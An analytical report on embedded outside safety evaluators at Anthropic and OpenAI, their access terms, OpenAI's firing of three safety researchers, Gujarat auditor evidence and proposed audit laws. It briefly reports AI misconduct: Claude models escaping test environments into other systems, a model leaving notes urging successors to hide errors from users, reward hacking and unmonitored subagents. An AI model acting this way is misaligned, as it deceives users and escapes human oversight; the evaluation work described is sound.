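Amodei and the October announcement both compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside the largest banks. Krell also pointed out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He called the six evaluators a pilot and said the real test was whether Anthropic would admit more as its models became more capable.

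He is right that six people can't certify a whole company, but a small team can learn a lot about a narrow question. One METR researcher had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, as METR reported on 22 October. AI agents can also do some of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation.

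The six also have an advantage over most auditors because Anthropic's employees can tell them where to look. This depends on employees feeling free to confide in them. Someone who wants to report a manager may hesitate to do it on a company laptop or in a company office, so METR's request for private interviews matters. It would matter even more if Anthropic kept the idea of having staff watch the evaluators at work, but neither CNA nor Infobae reports whether it did.

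Any serious problem the six find will be good evidence, even though the team is small. If they report finding nothing, readers will need to know which systems they examined and which they didn't. They could make their sample more informative by not announcing in advance what they will inspect, because staff would then have to keep everything in order. Even so, six people would have trouble reviewing every model in time if Anthropic released several in quick succession.

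Two other specialists were more positive, though neither disputed Krell's arithmetic. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared it to letting a reviewer see how a student reached the answers as well as the finished homework. He said its value would depend on what the researchers could examine and whether their findings improved the systems.

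### Results by late November

On 23 November, METR's list of publications included no work credited to the embedded team. It did include reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but METR had begun both under earlier arrangements. METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but the list had no report on them yet. Five weeks is not long for a new team, so the lack of a report is weak evidence about whether the arrangement works.

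There is also no sign that the six have changed a model, a safeguard or a launch. For now, the arrangement gets the lowest grade, "no recorded effect".

Amodei returned to the subject that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that a law on frontier AI should require them. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his statement that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

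Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were doing something good by letting evaluators in, but hadn't given the full employee-like access they had promised because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. The criticism is fair when applied to model architecture, which Anthropic excludes and lists as an exception to what its staff would share with a colleague. On publication, though, Anthropic came close to what Amodei had promised. He had asked for no editorial control over key findings, and METR can now publish its conclusions over the company's objections, even if it can't always publish the evidence.

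## OpenAI's four assessors and the dismissal of three safety researchers

On 12 September, the day Dario Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. An employee who works on safety can normally look up how a model was trained, read colleagues' discussions and question the person who ran an experiment. The outside evaluators who were given access in November can do much less of this. By November, OpenAI had also fired three employees who had worked closely with outside evaluators.

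### The dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the team from METR and Redwood. The reason for the dismissals is disputed.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three researchers had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI's research leaders repeated this on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and denied that the dismissals were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out". The note doesn't identify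 the information or its recipients, and doesn't mention METR.

In a post on X quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He says he was told verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he got no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

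CNBC reports that both men believe they were dismissed for communicating with evaluators. In his own post, however, Korbak says that OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason, but he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni gives a broader explanation, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, saying that the three put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

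These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns, but doesn't deny in its note that the sensitive information went to an outside evaluator. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI thought he had no authority to share, the company could consider it a breach of policy even if he considered it part of his job. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, though this claim comes from the people accused. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is ordinary for an employer but means outsiders can't test the accusation.

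In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies, the three researchers urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied to the letter the next day, saying it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR was one of the four it named in November, so the company at least did not break off the relationship.

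### Why evaluators need staff who will talk

Evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists. An employee can tell them which experiment failed, which monitor the staff don't trust, or which records are missing from the folder they received. Employees can also contradict the company's official answers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

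The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right about everything the three did. Employees who deal with an assessor have to judge how much they may say. They know that OpenAI fired three colleagues for mishandling information but may not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so it is safer for them to say less.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is based on private conversations, and OpenAI disputes the impression it gives. Its research leaders wrote that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and that many of the company's researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could probably reassure staff more by publishing exactly what they may tell an assessor, which it could do without discussing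 the three cases.

### The four agreements

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. One of them, Transluce, is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for overseeing them. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research published its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table also draws on OpenAI's descriptions of the four projects, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. "Not reported" means the coverage in Mother Jones and ITPro doesn't give the detail.

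| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone notice? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing checks miss? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems during training? |
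| Team | Six people | Not reported | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Data | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning, monitoring records | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
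| Who chooses the interviewees | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |

Apollo plans to examine four claims in two stages: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. In Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favour what they thought the grader wanted over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning progressed, which gives Apollo reason to worry about the first claim. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training advising future versions to hide errors from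 users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will get relevant code and datasets to check the claim about training, along with results from reinforcement learning runs, including the model's rewards and written reasoning. It can also put its own questions to intermediate checkpoints. Apollo had far less access when it reviewed Claude Opus 4, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data would make it look bad.

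METR will set its own priorities within a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A run of that size presumably leads to a future product, so METR could find a problem in time for OpenAI to fix it before release. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and Redwood have already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a broader stress test, but they haven't settled what it will cover.

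Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI runs after post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. These tests look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). If they miss one of these problems, OpenAI's leadership could approve a model based on a misleading result. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models it receives.

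Goodfire has the assignment most likely to change a model. It will look for faults during training runs, and OpenAI expects its own researchers to use the findings to make improvements. That would count as influence of the second grade. But OpenAI's researchers are also the main audience for the findings, so the public may learn little from them. Mowshowitz thinks the assignment looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which seem particularly relevant to Goodfire.

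### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found there, subject to redaction. If the records didn't settle the matter, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions.

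A rule like this is reasonable because an engineer may misremember or know about only one of several monitors, and a casual remark shouldn't appear in a public report as the company's position. A formal attestation is also stronger evidence, because OpenAI has to answer for it if it is false.

However, asking for an attestation could expose the source. If only four people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI might easily guess who had told Apollo. An engineer who had just seen OpenAI dismiss three colleagues for mishandling information would have to consider that risk before speaking, even if the company had approved the conversation.

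The rules are stricter for anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. If such an employee approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could prevent an accidental leak, but it makes Apollo a poor place to take a complaint about management. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Assessors who already know whom to ask for can use that process, but employees can't safely rely on it to raise something privately.

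### Transluce's route to the board

Unlike Nathan Labenz when he worried about GPT-4, Transluce has the right to take disagreements and concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first goes to its contact at the company and can then escalate to executives and the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

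Labenz's warning ended up back with the team he was complaining about, but Transluce's findings will reach the committee in Transluce's own words, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. The board can reverse a release decision, so this lets an outside evaluator directly warn people who have the power to act. They don't have to act on the warning, or respond to it before a launch.

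The committee matters more because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one. If the worst behaviour appears in that model, the public report will omit it, and the threat of bad publicity will do little to make OpenAI fix the problem. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information elsewhere in the report. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

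Transluce also has to ask for any access beyond the initial agreement, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish its requests and whether OpenAI approved them, which should be useful because readers otherwise wouldn't know about a refusal.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. OpenAI says it would cover more models and include deeper access to its alignment tests and information on how the results inform its release decisions. An outsider could then learn whether a bad result ever delays a model, or whether staff explain it away and proceed. But the two organisations haven't finalised the details, and this information would reveal less than attending the release meetings or reading their minutes.

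### The distance from "employee-like"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI does let assessors use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and unreleased models. But employees don't have to leave after six weeks or ask permission to talk to a colleague. Von Arx adds that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

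Staff might discuss a worrying result on Slack before anyone writes it up. OpenAI has reason not to open every discussion to outsiders, because some will be irrelevant or commercially sensitive, but it could have offered the channels about safety testing. Anthropic's terms give METR access closer to an employee's, both to internal tools and to conversations with staff.

The assessors also have a narrower job than Amodei had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. For example, METR could find misaligned behaviour in a training run without learning whether OpenAI followed its own rules when it decided to continue the run.

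Korbak argues that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access and aren't just "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly abandoning. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer. Both men have an obvious grievance against the company, but the published terms largely support what they say.

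Mother Jones objects that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not decide so much of what the assessors investigate or set different terms for each of them. The objection to different terms is less convincing, since a group studying a model's internal activity needs different access from one reviewing test documents. The objection to OpenAI's control is stronger, because OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides which employees Apollo can interview, which gives it some control over how its own claims are checked.

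Some critics were more generous. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's project extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz considered the partners credible and the work valuable, and was glad OpenAI had done it, but insisted that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because the agreements give outsiders much that they didn't have before but still fall well short of what Altman said OpenAI would provide.

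### Why OpenAI limited access and the assessors agreed

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It says its protocols, developed with their input, balance access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI had recently lost control of its agents, so it has good reason to be careful about who can use its internal systems, but those concerns already existed in September when Altman made the promise.

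OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September. The accord encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI cited the accord rather than the pledge.

In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to act. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit can't be why OpenAI began the programme, because OpenAI was already finalising contracts in October and Transluce announced its agreement on Friday 13 November. But public anger over the Hugging Face attack came well before all of this.

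The assessors accepted terms they considered inadequate because otherwise they would probably have seen much less. Transluce expects to learn things in OpenAI's offices that outside evaluators generally can't, and it hopes the pilot will lead to the broader assessment in 2027. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. For Apollo Research, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work was essential. It calls this "meta-transparency". If OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo can at least tell readers that its conclusion is weaker as a result.

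Only days earlier, on 8 November, Apollo had published a post arguing that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify claims about scheming, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Four months of access limited to approved topics and employees is hard to describe as persistent or deep. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, which is fair if another step follows. Apollo also has commercial interests, since it is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) and builds software for monitoring AI agents. Its opinion of OpenAI's monitoring would carry more weight if its final report addressed the overlap between that business and its assessment.

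Small evaluators have limited bargaining power to get better terms. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and six of them work on the Anthropic arrangement. Refusing OpenAI's offer would have made a point about the pledge, but OpenAI might then have invited a less demanding evaluator.

### Apollo's complaint in December

By 4 December, Apollo was publicly unhappy with the pilot. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo may struggle to answer even its first question, whether training encourages subversion, because models go through several kinds of training and a problem could arise in a part Apollo never sees.

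EconoTimes is a small outlet, and its article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI reduced the access after signing or the two sides understood the same terms differently. The article also includes no direct reply from OpenAI to Meinke. The complaint is still plausible because Apollo had agreed to work only on specified models during specified periods, and had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

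Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. This time Apollo has negotiated the right to explain why if it can't reach a conclusion, and it spoke up early, while OpenAI could still widen Apollo's access. Whether OpenAI does so will be a better measure of Apollo's leverage than the original agreement. There is no sign yet that any of the four assessors has changed a model, a safeguard or a launch under these agreements, so the programme gets the lowest grade, "no recorded effect".

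## Rules that would fix an evaluator's position, and evidence from other industries

When Apollo complained in December about its access at OpenAI, it had only an agreement with the company to rely on. Most outside evaluators are in a similar position, since a developer chooses them, largely sets their terms and decides whether to invite them back. That probably affects what they report, but the AI cases can't show how much, because nobody can compare METR's reports with the ones it would have written if no company could turn it away. Economists have made that kind of comparison for pollution auditors in India.

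### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays an audit firm, which measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme's rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

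Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules there:

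- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

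The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of these plants. For particulates (soot and dust), 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Auditors had put nearly three-quarters of their particulate readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

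The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors. But auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

About six months after the last audit visit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

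Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found more than ten times the permitted pollution, but in fewer than 10% of cases where readings were slightly above the limit. Honest audits changed a factory's behavior mainly when it had reason to fear the regulator.

The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus. They also argue that the rules depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements.

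The old system already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification, which are also common proposals for AI evaluators. These measures did not prevent widespread false reporting while factories chose and paid their auditors and nobody regularly checked the readings.

### How AI evaluation differs

Pollution has units, a legal limit and a standard sampling method, so a second team can show that the first was wrong. AI evaluators have no comparable measure for most of the dangers they look for. For example, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A second evaluator could check whether the first had described its evidence fairly, but a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate.

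Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked at the plants in the trial, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three of them, some of which might lack the right expertise.

The misconduct also differs. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings, and nobody has shown that METR, Apollo or AISI did anything like that. METR has admitted to milder effects, such as letting its need for good relations with companies influence what it left out. A central fund wouldn't do much about this, because METR already refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, but it would do more for a paid evaluator like Faculty. For METR, the equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment would be a right of entry that the developer couldn't withdraw.

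### Bank examiners

Bank examiners have a right of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, reports that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently on site at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report to the Comptroller, and the agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

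Bank examiners' reports are confidential, but examiners don't need publicity because an agency with legal powers reads what they write. At Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions but no authority backs it, so a right to publish matters more to METR than to a bank examiner.

Anthropic's CEO compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have more power than these evaluators currently do. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they apply rules that the bank didn't write. METR's six people are at Anthropic by invitation, and the main rules they could check the company against are its own. Federal meat inspectors have even more power than bank supervisors, because a US slaughterhouse can't process animals for food unless an inspector is present. No outside evaluator has comparable power over the release of an AI model.

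### What the new rules give an outsider

A law or code could give an outside evaluator access to the company, a right to publish or a say in a release. "Not reported" in the table means the published summaries discussed below don't include that detail.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Entry | Right to publish | Say over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Yes, with two exceptions | Not reported | No |
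| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit | The law sets publication requirements for the results | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No | Not reported | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | A bill in Congress, still a proposal in November | Every six months | Not reported | Not reported |
| White House accord | In place since September; voluntary | Encouraged | Not reported | No |

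The EU's code calls for the deepest access to the model itself. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), must have qualified independent evaluators assess its general-purpose models for "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators should get access that includes the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Few evaluators in the earlier cases could examine a model's internal activity.

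The developer may skip the outside assessment if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce. But a developer that offers evaluators one week and a restrictive contract might also fail to find any, so the scope of the exception depends on what counts as reasonable. Signing the code is also optional. In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

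Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move from self-reporting to verification. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results.

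The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer followed the law, which requires developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if an expert would consider its safety thresholds far too high. It may also release several models between yearly audits. The developer hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but Illinois will need to enforce that requirement better than Gujarat did.

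SB 315 also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This could help outside evaluators indirectly, because an employee who is afraid to confide in an assessor would have another way to report concerns.

California's two laws regulate evaluators but don't require developers to admit them. Under SB 813, passed in September 2026, an organisation can apply to the state for designation as an "independent verification organization" by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The law directs these organisations to obtain the designation by 2028, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.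 A public list of qualified evaluators would be useful and could make a later audit requirement easier to introduce. But designation alone resembles the certification that Gujarat's auditors already had.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. These organisations would verify that the developers were controlling catastrophic risks. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

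Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the Act would create a market for verification and draw expertise out of the AI companies. They also expect insurers to cover AI risks more readily once they have an assessment they can trust. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model. The argument is plausible, but auditors in Gujarat's market competed on price and leniency. Whether the market created by the Act would reward accuracy depends on who chooses and pays the verifier.

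The White House accord only encourages companies to use an outside evaluator, so it gives the evaluator no right that a company couldn't refuse.

Stronger rules would probably be popular. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if the standards slowed AI progress. In a poll by Fathom, 67% had a positive impression of verification organisations, though probably few of them knew much about how one would work.

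### Taking a concern above management

Even an evaluator with full access needs someone to tell when a developer ignores a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The evaluator reports to a senior employee responsible for safety, who must answer for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.
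3. If the company's own oversight fails, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body, which may be able to investigate or order a remedy.

Evaluators can sometimes have influence without these rules. During METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026, its researcher found a bug that left some AI agents' helpers, called subagents, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The placement therefore reached the second grade of influence, a changed safeguard, though there is no sign that it affected a release. But Anthropic had every reason to make such a quick repair. An escalation route would matter more if a repair meant postponing a product.

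Reporting to a senior employee might not achieve much at Anthropic, because the obvious recipient, the Responsible Scaling Officer, helps make the decisions an evaluator might dispute. Reporting to the board would probably have more effect at OpenAI, where the board can reverse a release decision, than at Anthropic, where the board and Trust don't normally vote on one.

Reporting to a government body would reverse the terms in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which stop a supplier from volunteering confidential findings to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues want the agreement to state beforehand how serious a concern must be to justify a report, which agency would receive it and what the evaluator must still leave out. They do not specify which criteria should trigger an escalation, though a developer and an evaluator would be most likely to disagree about this. They also concede that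 government escalation may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because developers could decline to take part. For now, they recommend escalating concerns only as far as the board and adding the government later.

In the United States, the government body would presumably be CAISI, which has no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could take models offline, but an evaluator might hesitate to report a problem if the response could be that drastic.

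### Terms for access and publication

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments in which evaluators have the same access as staff who do similar work. The developer would grant requests for more information unless it gave a specific reason for refusing. They see one-off reviews as a weaker substitute, partly because a developer may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Food and drug inspectors deal with a related problem by arriving unannounced, so that a factory has no time to clean up first.

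They want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive facts in narrow categories, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. It would then have to say which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. This would make the evaluators' influence much easier to trace.

In its October 2026 proposal, METR asks developers to guarantee timely publication and private interviews with staff. Private interviews would be especially useful at OpenAI, where employees may be wary of talking to outsiders after the dismissals.

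In their open letter of September 2026, evaluators asked for a ban on outside business between an evaluator and the developer it assesses. The AI Evaluator Forum has set out similar conditions, which Charnock and colleagues adopt as a minimum. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid large commercial ties to the developer, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. METR meets the condition on payment, but none of these conditions would stop a company from excluding METR after a critical report.

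### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They want the lowest to become the norm for frontier AI and the second to become the near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions. Stating the level on each report would help readers, who might otherwise treat METR's two weeks with a GPT-5.1 model and its 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research as similar evidence.

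They also propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, such as when the company updates the model. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but developers would have to give another outside body access to the same confidential evidence.

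A November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues proposes using a fund to separate who pays from who evaluates, much as the Gujarat trial did. It would also limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system. Under that rule, nobody could have presented ARC's tests of an early GPT-4 as a verdict on the version OpenAI released.

They disagree with Charnock and colleagues about embedding. They warn that evaluators who work inside the companies on the companies' terms may come to see evaluation as a service to developers, and they want more attention to how hospitals, employers and others use AI. Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, evaluates AI systems and might benefit from this wider market. The warning is still fair, since both Anthropic and OpenAI set the limits of their embedded programmes. But it is a reason to change those terms rather than to keep evaluators outside,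 and a legal right of entry would do much to change them.

### Secrecy, cost and capture

Developers' main objection is the risk to their trade secrets. An evaluator in the office could learn them accidentally by overhearing a conversation or seeing confidential material on a screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, activity logs, separate rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Lawyers in patent cases already read an opponent's source code on a secured computer without taking copies. With strict enough rules, evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

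Evaluators' notes can also create legal trouble. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators could therefore produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself, while a less careful rival that invites none avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues treat the risk as one that developers largely have to accept. The risk is a good reason to apply the same requirement to every large developer.

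Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size, although each assessment would take up engineers' and lawyers' time. The shortage of evaluators is more serious. An organisation that sends people to work inside a developer may have to take them off tests of models that are about to launch. If a law required audits faster than the field could train people, unqualified firms could fill the gap, and audits could become what Brundage and colleagues call a "checkbox exercise". Illinois has given the field until 2028 to prepare.

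Long stays inside a company can also make evaluators too sympathetic to it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having their findings reviewed by coworkers who don't work at the developer. Rotation requires more trained people than most evaluation organizations have. Review by coworkers conflicts with Anthropic's terms, which prevent METR's team from showing confidential evidence to the rest of METR.

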